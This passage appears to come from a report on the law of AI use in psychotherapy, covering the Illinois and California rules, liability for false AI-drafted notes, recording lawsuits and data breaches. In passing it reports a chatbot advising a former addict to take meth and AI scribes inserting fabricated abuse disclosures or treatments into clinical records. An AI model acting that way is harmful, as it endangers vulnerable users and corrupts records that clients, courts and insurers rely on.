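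A complete review could therefore take longer than if the therapist wrote the notes herself. In practice, she has to rely on memory to spot omissions. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy advises therapists to reason independently first, and it also wants tools to link each statement to the part of the transcript it came from. Links would make checking each sentence much faster, but they work only while the transcript exists. If a vendor deletes the transcript before the therapist signs the note, she loses her best means of checking the note.

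The other bodies offer less guidance. BACP's video describes the therapist as an "ethical gate" that AI output must pass through, but doesn't explain what she should do with six drafts at the end of the day. Sharp warns that tired psychologists may copy and paste. BACP, NASW and the American Counseling Association don't specify how closely or how soon after the session a therapist should read a draft, or whether checking a sample against transcripts is enough.

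A workable routine would focus on the most serious errors. After writing down her own impressions, the therapist could check every statement in the draft about risk, medication, diagnosis and plans, add anything missing, and sign the note the same day. Once a month, she could compare one note with its full transcript to see what she tends to overlook. Nobody has tested this routine, and it would still miss some errors. If she finds an error after signing, BACP's general rule on things that go wrong would probably require her to tell the client promptly, apologize and limit the harm.

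Even this shorter review needs time that an employer may not give her. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy acknowledges that human oversight adds to clinicians' workload, and holds both organizations and individuals responsible for making sure clinicians know how to monitor AI. University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026) reports that the vast majority of 103 social workers surveyed got little guidance from their employer and had few policies to follow. If a clinic uses the time a scribe saves to add a seventh client, the therapist is still responsible for checking all seven notes, but she has no agreed minimum review time to show her manager.

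## Laws on what therapists may delegate to AI

Since August 1, 2025, Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has specified which tasks therapists may delegate to AI. The state can fine therapists who violate it, whereas professional bodies mostly offer advice on AI. California's legislature passed a similar bill a year after the Illinois law took effect, but the governor vetoed it.

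Illinois legislators worried mainly about chatbots that act as therapists. *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), an announcement from IDFPR, the department that licenses the state's therapists, cites a news report of a chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. The department worked on the bill with legislators and the state's social workers' association, and both chambers passed it unanimously. The act also covers the tools that licensed therapists use themselves, but some of its wording fits those tools badly.

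### What Illinois permits and forbids

The act permits therapists to use AI for administrative and supplementary support. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support means other tasks that don't involve therapeutic communication, such as preparing client records ("including therapy notes"), analyzing anonymized data to track progress, and finding outside resources for the client. Other tasks can qualify in either category. The therapist remains fully responsible for what the tool produces and how it uses data.

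If a session is recorded or transcribed, the therapist can use AI for supplementary support only with the client's consent. She must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client must then agree in writing, on paper or electronically, and can withdraw consent later. Closing a pop-up or accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things doesn't count as consent.

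A licensed professional may not allow AI to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without her review and approval
- "detect emotions or mental states"

Only the ban on recommendations and plans has an exception for work the therapist reviews. The ban on therapeutic communication covers reassurance and emotional support, so a therapist can't have a chatbot comfort her clients between sessions, even if she reads every conversation afterward.

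After a hearing, the department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. Suppose a therapist records weekly sessions with 25 clients for four weeks with only their spoken consent. The maximum would be $250,000 if the department counted each client as a violation, and $1 million if it counted each session. It would probably impose far less for a paperwork mistake that harmed nobody.

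The act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counselors and advanced practice psychiatric nurses, but excludes physicians. A psychiatrist could therefore use software that a nurse in the same clinic could not. But another section allows only "licensed professionals" to provide psychotherapy. Read literally, that section would bar psychiatrists from providing it, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

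### Four uses under the Illinois act

An AI scribe is the easiest case because the act lists therapy notes as a permitted use. The therapist must give the client written notice and get written consent. Nadia, the invented client who agreed to a scribe in conversation, would have to agree in writing in Illinois, and her therapist's entry in the file wouldn't be enough. The notice can be short, since the act doesn't specifically require the therapist to explain where the company stores the recording or for how long. But consent must also be "informed", so a client who learned about the storage only later might argue that hers wasn't.

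Using an AI scribe could still break the law if the software infers a client's mood to fill in the note's template. A draft that reports anxiety after a client says she has felt anxious all week summarizes her words, but if she never mentions anxiety and the draft describes her mood as anxious, the software has arguably detected an emotion. An Illinois therapist can avoid this by removing any mood field from the template and describing the client's mood herself.

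A therapist probably doesn't need written consent to dictate her own summary after an unrecorded session. Therapy by text message is harder to classify because the platform stores the whole conversation, and it is unclear under the act whether storing it counts as recording a session.

In the second case, Nadia's therapist types an anonymous summary of her history into a chatbot and asks for a treatment plan. Nobody has recorded a session, so Illinois doesn't require the therapist to tell Nadia. Treatment plans aren't among the act's examples of supplementary support, but its ban on unreviewed plans suggests that reviewed ones are legal.

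However, the act doesn't define "review and approval", so a therapist who skims the plan for ten seconds and one who checks every goal with Nadia could both claim to have approved it. The department might accuse the one who only skimmed it of letting AI make an independent decision, but it would need evidence of how she used the plan.

The third case is software that scores how closely a therapist follows a treatment method and also rates the client's distress. The client would have to consent to this specific purpose, and consent to note-writing alone wouldn't be enough. Scoring technique is probably lawful, but rating distress probably isn't, because it normally means detecting an emotion, and the therapist's review doesn't make that legal.

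She could argue that the software only analyzes words and that "detect" means reading faces or voices. The argument might succeed, because the act doesn't define "detect", but relying on it would be a considerable risk. The ban also doesn't specify whose emotions it covers, so it might even apply to a rating of the therapist's warmth. More worryingly, suicidal intent is a mental state, so a program that searches transcripts for signs of suicide risk the therapist missed could be illegal, although it might protect clients.

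Live prompting, the fourth case, is the hardest to judge. The therapist speaks every word, so the model doesn't interact directly with the client. But supplementary support can't involve therapeutic communication, and a live prompt is meant to influence what the therapist says next. Many prompts are also therapeutic recommendations, which she would have to review and approve within seconds. A therapist who rejects a suggestion after reading it has clearly used her own judgment, but one who repeats a chatbot's answers, as Declan's therapist did, comes close to letting the chatbot conduct the session. Illinois therapists would be safer without live prompting until the department or a court clarifies the rule.

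### California's SB 903

Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, and a growing number of people ask chatbots for help. Padilla introduced Senate Bill 903 in January 2026. He modeled it on the Illinois act, according to the state medical board, quoted in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026).

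The sponsors included the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, the California Behavioral Health Association and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. State documents differ on another sponsor. The Senate's analysis of the veto lists the California Board of Psychology, while the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the California Psychological Association. Both organizations supported the bill.

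The Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses family therapists, clinical social workers and counselors, had already received a few complaints about AI in therapy within the past year. One was about a therapist who used AI to write notes without the complainant's consent. Others were about a therapist who accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI tool and a therapist who used AI to guide interactions with a client during a session. The analysis doesn't include the outcomes of these complaints. The board estimated that SB 903 could add about 150 complaints a year, an increase of 5%.

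An early version of the bill closely followed the Illinois act. It required written consent, banned emotion detection completely and set penalties of up to $10,000. Legislators later relaxed much of this. The final version accepted spoken consent if the therapist documented it, although the board had recommended written consent because it leaves a clearer record. Clients who refused to be recorded would have kept all their rights to care. The final version also dropped the $10,000 penalties and left enforcement to the licensing boards. It covered psychiatrists and trainees as well as other therapists.

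| Use of AI | Illinois act | SB 903, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Allowed with written notice and consent | Allowed with spoken or written notice and consent |
| Treatment plan from typed notes | Allowed if the therapist reviews and approves it | Allowed if a licensed professional reviews and approves it |
| Score that rates a client's distress | Probably banned | Allowed with review, and with consent if AI records or transcribes the session |
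| Live prompting | Unclear | Also unclear, but easier to defend |

Live prompting would have been easier to defend in California because SB 903 also allowed AI tools that "enhance clinical capacity", as long as the professional remained responsible for all clinical decisions and communications.

SB 903 would also have made employers who choose the software responsible for using it lawfully. Licensing boards could not have disciplined a therapist for violating the bill if a feature outside her control was the only cause and her employer had "expressly or effectively" required the tool. That could have protected therapists under the kind of pressure some Kaiser staff described. The Illinois act has no such protection.

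Neither SB 903 nor the Illinois act directly requires a therapist to read an AI-drafted note before signing it. The board pointed out that SB 903 required a professional to review AI analysis of client data but had no such requirement for progress notes. The Illinois act gives therapists a strong reason to read the note by holding them responsible for it, but a direct requirement would be clearer.

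### Why the governor vetoed it

Opponents included the California Medical Association, the California Hospital Association, telehealth companies and technology trade groups. Teladoc Health argued that clinicians should decide which tools suit their patients. It also said an existing California law requires chatbots to detect users' emotions or mental states to respond to suicidal thoughts. ATA Action, another opponent, argued that emotion-detecting tools help clinicians check on patients between sessions. The medical board considered the wording on emotions unclear and possibly unnecessary, and asked for evidence of how the Illinois act had affected people there.

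Amendments in July allowed AI to detect emotions if a professional reviewed the result, but these opponents still didn't support the bill. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1 on August 30, and the Senate passed it 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. In his veto message, he supported setting limits on AI in health care but called the bill "overly broad". He wrote that it would drastically limit clinicians' use of tools that already benefit care, partly by requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions. He also called its definition of psychotherapy services "poorly crafted" and said it would cover general-purpose AI systems not designed for therapy. He encouraged the bill's author to try again the following year.

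His objection to the screening rule has some merit. The bill would have let software give people a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a professional without prior approval. But a professional would have had to approve any AI assessment of how urgently someone needed therapy, which is a lot of work for a service that screens thousands of people. However, a mistake in that assessment could leave a suicidal person on a waiting list.

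The definition was broad, covering services "provided to diagnose or treat" a mental health or substance use disorder without specifying who or what provided them. In his message, Newsom didn't object to asking clients before recording their sessions, and the bill expressly allowed AI to help with notes. A narrower bill could keep both provisions.

### What AB 1979 does instead

The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), a guide for therapists, reports that Newsom did sign Assembly Bill 1979, which covers health care more generally. The California Nurses Association sponsored it. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the July 2 version of the bill requires health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when decision-support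 software informs a patient's care.

These organizations also can't have AI independently perform clinical work that requires a license, as CalMatters reports, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in such work. Licensing boards can go to court to stop violations. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) describes an April version of the bill that expressly allowed AI for documentation that involves no professional judgment. This suggests that legislators weren't trying to stop clinicians from using AI scribes.

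AB 1979 could help a therapist in a group practice whose manager expects her to follow the software's treatment suggestions, because the practice must leave her able to disagree. But the July version doesn't specifically mention therapists who work alone, and the Board of Behavioral Sciences mentions no rule in AB 1979 on consent to recording when it compares the two bills. California therapists must still follow the state's general laws on privacy and recording.

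An older California law, AB 3030, requires health care organizations to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information. It exempts written messages that a licensed professional has reviewed. Hope's therapist, who sent an AI-written condolence message as her own, would probably not have broken this law in California. The message wasn't clearly about clinical information, and it would have been exempt anyway if the therapist had reviewed it.

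### Across state and national borders

The Board of Behavioral Sciences lists Pennsylvania, Florida and Nevada as other states that have begun to develop laws on AI in mental health therapy. Therapists who see clients by video may have to follow more than one state's rules. The Illinois act covers therapy offered to the public in Illinois, so an Illinois-licensed therapist living in California still has to follow it when she sees a client in Chicago. It is less clear whether the act covers her sessions with clients in other states.

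European data protection law regulates how therapists handle client data, not which tasks they may delegate to AI. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection, and the UK has a similar law. Explicit consent is one legal basis for processing health data, but providing health care under a duty of confidentiality can be another. The law may therefore allow a therapist to use an AI scribe without the client's explicit consent, even where a professional body such as BACP requires that consent.

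Under European rules, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it to do. Software that only transcribes speech is less likely to count than software meant to help diagnose a client or choose a treatment. A note-taking tool that starts suggesting diagnoses may therefore fall under stricter rules, even if the therapist bought it only to write notes.

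## Who is liable for a wrong note or an exposed recording

Few US laws specifically address AI mistakes in therapy. Liability for a false note or a leaked session recording depends mostly on older law about negligence, confidentiality and recording, much of which varies by state. Tom and Grace, the clients in the cases below, are fictional.

### A false history of abuse in a custody case

Tom is getting divorced and sees a therapist about panic attacks. In one session he says that he shouts at his seven-year-old son at bedtime and feels ashamed of it. The AI scribe's draft adds that he disclosed past physical abuse of his son, an error like those therapists on Alma reported. His therapist has six drafts to finish and signs this one without noticing the error. Eight months later, a court-appointed custody evaluator asks Tom to release his therapy records. Tom agrees because he knows of nothing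 damaging in them, and the evaluator quotes the sentence about abuse in a report recommending supervised visits.

If Tom sues for malpractice, he has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Duty is easy to prove, since a therapist owes her client reasonable care, which includes keeping an accurate record.

Breach means that she did less than a reasonably careful therapist would have done, and an expert witness usually explains that standard to the court. Signing a note unread would be hard to defend when professional bodies tell clinicians to check AI drafts. Many record systems log when a user opens and signs a note, so Tom's lawyer may be able to show that she spent 11 seconds on it. She would have a better defense if she had read the draft properly and missed something subtler, such as a goal that nobody set, because an expert could testify that careful therapists miss such things too.

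To prove causation, Tom has to show that the court would probably have given him more time with his son without the sentence. The evaluator quoted it, which helps him. But if the evaluator also relied on a police report about Tom, the judge might have ordered supervised visits anyway. The harm could include lost time with his son, legal fees and distress. The fees are the easiest to calculate, and many states restrict damages for distress alone.

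Tom and his therapist also both need evidence of what he said. Alma and Upheal told ClearHealthCosts that their platform automatically deletes the data behind a note once the therapist finalizes it. This protects Tom from hackers, but it leaves him and his therapist with only their memories to challenge a signed note. Once the therapist expects a lawsuit, she has to stop any deletion she controls, because a court can penalize her for destroying evidence. She should correct the note with a dated addition and leave the original visible, since a silent change would look like tampering.

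The false sentence also creates a problem separate from Tom's lawsuit. US states require therapists to report suspected child abuse, so anyone who reads that Tom disclosed abuse and finds no report will think his therapist broke that law. Her best answer is that he never said it, which means admitting that she signed a false record.

Frederic Reamer, a social work professor who testifies in lawsuits and licensing cases, told ClearHealthCosts that the quality of a clinician's documentation often decides the outcome. He predicted that opposing lawyers would find AI errors in subpoenaed notes and use them against the clinicians who signed the notes, though he didn't expect this to be common. He based the prediction partly on therapists' accounts of errors they had failed to catch.

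### The licensing board, the employer and the vendor

A licensing board can discipline Tom's therapist even if he loses his lawsuit, because it generally needs to show only that she fell below professional standards, not that she harmed him. Either Tom or his former wife could file the complaint. The board might order training or supervised practice for one careless note, and consider suspending the therapist's license if it found dozens. In Illinois, the state could also fine her if she had used the scribe without written consent.

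If the therapist is a clinic's employee, Tom can probably sue the clinic too, since employers are generally liable for what employees do as part of their jobs. He could also argue that the clinic was itself negligent, for example because it bought the scribe without testing it or left therapists no time to read the drafts. The therapist remains liable in either case. If she is an independent contractor, as many therapists on online platforms are, it is much harder to hold the clinic liable for her mistakes.

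The vendor's contract probably makes the therapist responsible for checking every draft. Such contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap what the vendor owes, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a therapist who pays $60 a month could recover at most $720 from the vendor, even if the error cost her $40,000. Some contracts also require the therapist to cover the vendor's costs if a client sues it. Alma and Upheal's joint statement similarly describes therapists as responsible "to sign off on every note to ensure accuracy."

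Those terms bind the therapist but usually not Tom, who never agreed to them. He can sue the vendor for negligence or argue that the scribe was a defective product, though courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. The vendor will answer that it supplied only a draft and that a licensed professional approved it. That argument is strong when the error is obvious, but weaker if the vendor advertised its notes as ready to sign or knew about a fault and didn't warn anyone.

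In a newsletter quoted by ClearHealthCosts, New York lawyer Bruce Hillowe writes that therapists remain "fully and exclusively responsible" for their records, including AI-generated ones. Therapists should plan on that basis, but "exclusively" probably overstates their liability in a lawsuit, because a court can often divide blame among several defendants.

### Treatment that never took place

A note that describes an intervention that never happened can get a therapist in trouble even if the client isn't harmed, because insurers use progress notes to check what they are paying for. Suppose Tom's therapist spends most of a session helping him fill in court forms, but the model's draft note describes 50 minutes of cognitive restructuring, a technique for testing anxious thoughts. If she signs the note and bills for psychotherapy, she is charging the insurer for treatment she didn't give.

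Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who knowingly submits a false claim to a program such as Medicare or Medicaid owes up to three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. For a $120 session, the tripled loss is $360, but the penalty is more than $14,000. The act doesn't punish honest mistakes, but "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and a therapist who habitually signs notes unread would have trouble showing that she took care. The false detail must also matter to payment, and an invented two-minute breathing exercise in an otherwise genuine session probably wouldn't.

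A therapist is more likely to have to repay an insurer than to face a fraud case. Auditors often check a sample of notes and apply the error rate to everything the insurer paid. If 5 notes in a sample of 50 don't support the bill, and the insurer has paid for 1,000 sessions at $120, the therapist may have to return $12,000. AI drafts can add to the risk by repeating stock phrases across notes, which looks like copying to an auditor.

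Drafts can also make real treatment look unbillable. One therapist on Alma's forum complained that the tool sometimes wrote that no interventions were reviewed. Another found that, for each goal in the client's treatment plan, the tool had added a line stating that the session hadn't addressed it. An insurer that read those lines might refuse to pay for a legitimate session.

Employers may have a financial interest in fuller notes. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a lawsuit over AI scribes at two California health systems, alleges that the systems adopted the software partly to capture more billable services. Billing for work that clinicians did but failed to write down is legitimate, but a tool set up to find billable work may also record work that nobody did.

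### Rejecting or following a tool's advice

A therapist can get into trouble for ignoring the software as well as for trusting it. Suppose a clinic's software rates a client as low risk and recommends ending treatment, but the therapist keeps seeing him because he has started giving away his possessions. Her manager might discipline her for wasting appointments. If she follows the recommendation instead and the client attempts suicide, the clinic might argue that she should have known not to rely on it.

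California's Assembly Bill 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they overrode a tool's advice, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac. It would also have limited a defense that blames the clinician for failing to override an AI output. Together, these provisions would have made it harder for an organization to press staff to follow its software and then blame them for doing so.

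Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, the same day he vetoed SB 903. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. The objection is fair for the retaliation provision, since deciding whether a therapist was right to keep a client in treatment takes clinical knowledge. But it doesn't apply to the provision on defenses, which courts would have interpreted. Bihorac notes that the veto message doesn't discuss that provision.

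That leaves AB 1979's more general protection for clinicians' judgment, along with existing liability law. Newsom also signed Senate Bill 503, which requires developers and users of certain tools to identify, document and reduce the risk of biased results. Those documents might help a client who sued over biased advice.

In a malpractice case, the court would ask whether a reasonable therapist could have made the same decision with the same information, so disagreeing with software isn't negligent in itself. But if the software flagged a remark about suicide and the therapist dismissed the alert without reading it, the client's family would show the jury that alert, and it would be powerful evidence against her. If she had read it and disagreed, one sentence in the file explaining why would help her a great deal, partly by showing that she had thought about it.

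### A leak from the vendor

Grace, a teacher, is in therapy for heavy drinking. She agreed to an AI scribe, and the vendor keeps the transcripts for as long as her therapist's account is open. After two years, a hacker breaks into the vendor's servers and posts 70 of her sessions online.

HIPAA covers Grace's therapist if she sends insurance claims electronically. A therapist who takes only private payment may fall outside HIPAA, though state privacy law still applies to her. A covered therapist needs a business associate agreement with the vendor before she sends it any client information. The agreement limits what the vendor may do with the data and requires the vendor to protect it and report breaches. A covered therapist who never signed one violated HIPAA when she uploaded her first session, however good the vendor's security was.

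With an agreement in place, the US health department can penalize the vendor directly for its own failures. HIPAA still requires the therapist to assess security risks. After a breach, she must also see that Grace is notified without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after the breach is discovered. The agreement may let the vendor send the letters, and it often states who pays for them, which matters to someone in solo practice with 200 current and former clients.

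Grace can complain to the health department, but HIPAA doesn't allow her to sue. She would have to sue under state law, and would probably name both the vendor and the therapist. In California, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act lets a patient claim $1,000 for a negligent release of records without proving actual damage, as Potter Handy point out in their complaint. If Grace can show that she lost a job because of the leak, she can claim that loss as well.

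A breach of ordinary medical records suggests how a court might treat a therapist and a vendor. Bloomberg Law's *Health Network Sued After Vendor Hack Exposed Patients’ Data* (2025) reports that a cyberattack on an IT contractor exposed the medical information of nearly 300,000 patients of Allegheny Health Network in Pittsburgh. In August 2026, a federal judge let most of the patients' case proceed against both the network and the contractor, according to Law360's *Data Breach Case Against Allegheny Health Mostly Advances*. Neither has been found liable, but the network did not get the case dismissed early by blaming its contractor, and a therapist may not be able to either.

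### A subpoena for the transcripts

Suppose nobody hacks the vendor, but Grace sues a driver who injured her and claims damages for anxiety. The driver's lawyer then subpoenas her therapist for every recording and transcript.

A lawyer can usually issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, so the therapist shouldn't simply hand over the files. Under HIPAA, she generally needs a court order, Grace's authorization, or assurances that Grace has had notice or that the lawyer has sought an order protecting the records. She also has to consider privilege, a rule that keeps confidential conversations between therapist and client out of court. The US Supreme Court recognized it for federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996, and states have their own versions. The privilege belongs to Grace, and her therapist should claim it for her unless Grace gives it up or a judge overrules it. But Grace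 may have put her own mental health at issue by claiming damages for anxiety, and in many states that opens at least some of her records.

The driver's lawyer might also argue that Grace lost the privilege when she agreed to send her sessions to the AI scribe company, because people can lose a privilege by letting an outsider hear the conversation. Courts generally don't treat an interpreter or a typist as an outsider, because the professional needs their help. A vendor that only transcribes and drafts notes under a confidentiality agreement looks much like a typist, but less so if it also uses the sessions to improve its own products. The question is new enough that a therapist can't promise her client how a judge would rule.

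Calling the transcript a psychotherapy note might give it extra protection, and Hillowe advises New York therapists to describe recordings that way in their consent forms. HIPAA's definition gives this some support, since it covers notes "in any medium" that document or analyze a counseling conversation, which could include a transcript. But the definition also requires that a mental health professional record the notes, and software recorded the transcript. The notes must be kept separate from the rest of the file, whereas many AI scribes keep the transcript beside the progress note. A full transcript also contains things the definition excludes, such as medication and symptoms. A consent form can't fix these problems, so the therapist should assume that the transcript is ordinary health information. A judge can order the disclosure of even a genuine psychotherapy note.

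In the most relevant decided case, *Raphael v. Mantei*, Gail Raphael asked a Washington State court for the audio of a video visit in which her doctor said she was withdrawing from Raphael's care. The clinic's AI scribe, DAX, had used the audio to draft a summary. On August 7, 2026, the judge ruled that helping doctors write their notes was an "administrative purpose", which exempts a recording from the state's law on patients' access to records. In Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the American Medical Association, which had filed a brief supporting the clinic's position, describes the ruling as one of the first of its kind.

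The ruling comes from one trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. It also covers less than the medical associations wanted. They argued that recordings, like dictation and handwritten notes, should be protected from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's evidence. According to Henry, the judge ruled on the access law, so the ruling doesn't settle what the driver's lawyer could get through discovery.

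The ruling may also hurt clients. Tom would need the recording to prove that he never confessed to abuse, but in Washington his therapist could cite *Raphael* to refuse a simple request for it. He might have to sue and seek it through discovery, and by then the vendor may have deleted it. A therapist who follows Hillowe's advice and calls the recording an office aid for writing the official record will also find it harder to claim under *Raphael* that it is her private analysis, kept apart from that record.

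### Lawsuits over secret recording

Patients have started suing health systems over AI scribes, mostly because they say nobody asked them. The suits mainly concern general medicine.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in November 2025 after reading the notes from his visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He wants damages, a corrected record and proper consent in future. His suit accuses Sharp of secretly recording patients and falsely documenting that they had agreed, as de Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. If he is right, Sharp's clinicians signed notes that falsely stated patients had given the consent that was supposed to make the recording legal.

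In April 2026, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Potter Handy wrote their complaint, which mainly argues that the scribe, Abridge, intercepts the conversation as it happens by sending the audio to outside servers. On this theory, the vendor listens without the patient's permission, and the clinician gives it access. Abridge isn't a defendant, according to Health Exec's *How to use ambient AI in healthcare*. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge's website offers clinicians scripts for asking permission, so a health system could hardly argue that asking was impractical.

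The theory's reach depends on the state. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, so a clinician who records without permission can break the law even if no vendor ever hears the audio. The Sutter plaintiffs claim $5,000 per violation under that law. If a court counted each session separately, a therapist who secretly recorded one client 12 times could owe $60,000. New York requires only one party's consent, which the clinician can give. The federal Wiretap Act generally works the same way unless the person recording intends to commit a crime or another legal wrong, so the plaintiffs' claim for up to $10,000 under that act looks weaker than their California claim.

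The vendor's status matters most under a separate California section that bans eavesdropping by outsiders. Some judges treat a vendor as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the recordings for its own purposes. Others treat it as an outsider if it is capable of using them that way, even if it never does. In August 2025, a federal judge in California chose this stricter "capability" test in a case about an AI system that takes pizza orders, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). A California therapist has good reason to choose a vendor whose contract forbids it to use sessions for its own purposes. The same clause would help her argue that the client's privilege survives.

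Two more suits became public in November 2026. In one, which concerns Allegheny Health Network, the plaintiffs argue that health care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). In the other, a parent accuses Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio of recording visits without telling the family and letting Abridge use the conversations to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes this, according to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. Ohio generally requires only one party's consent to a recording, so what Abridge did with the conversations may matter more there than the recording itself.

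| Health system | Suit | Main accusation | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare | California state court, November 2025 | Secret recording and false records of consent | Open in spring 2026 |
| Sutter Health and MemorialCare | Federal court in California, April 2026 | Recording and sending conversations to a vendor without informed consent | No ruling reported |
| Allegheny Health Network | Reported November 2026 | Breach of Pennsylvania's wiretapping law | Recently filed |
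| Dayton Children's Hospital | Federal court, reported November 2026 | Recording without notice, and use of conversations to improve the vendor's products | Hospital disputes the claims |

None of the four has produced a reported decision on whether the recording was legal, and decisions in related areas of law have gone both ways. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a suit over an AI phone service that recorded calls to dental offices, according to *AI Is Listening in Your Doctor's Office* (2026), a blog post for prostate cancer patients. In Pennsylvania, one court dismissed a wiretap claim about tracking software on a health system's website because the patients hadn't given enough specifics, according to Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026). A few months later, another judge let a similar claim proceed,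 according to Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row*. Patients suing over scribes may find it easier to be specific, since a recorded visit has a date and produces a note.

No lawsuit over an AI scribe in a psychotherapist's office appears to have become public. The Dayton case comes closest, because the parent's two children received mental health care at the hospital and the suit alleges that staff used the scribe in all types of visit. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss an interception suit against TherapyMatch, a platform for finding therapists (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*). That suit concerns information people entered online, not recorded sessions. But The Markup reported that health systems record mental health visits with Abridge, so a therapy case would not need a new legal theory.

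### What insurers and licensing boards have said

Malpractice insurers' public advice on AI scribes tends to match that of the professional bodies, which is to get consent, check the vendor and read the draft, but it doesn't tell a therapist whether her policy would pay. A malpractice policy normally covers lawsuits over careless treatment, which should include Tom's. It may exclude fines, repayments to insurers and damages for illegal recording, and the cost of notifying clients after a leak often falls under separate cyber insurance. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A therapist should ask her insurer in writing whether it covers notes drafted by AI and recordings held by a vendor, and keep the reply.

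Licensing boards have said little about individual cases. California's Board of Behavioral Sciences acknowledged a few complaints about therapists' use of AI, including one about notes, but didn't give the outcomes. No US board appears to have published a decision disciplining a therapist for an error in an AI-drafted note, and no US court appears to have decided a malpractice claim over one. Such cases can take years and many end in confidential settlements, so errors like the one in Tom's file could already have cost someone money without a public ruling.
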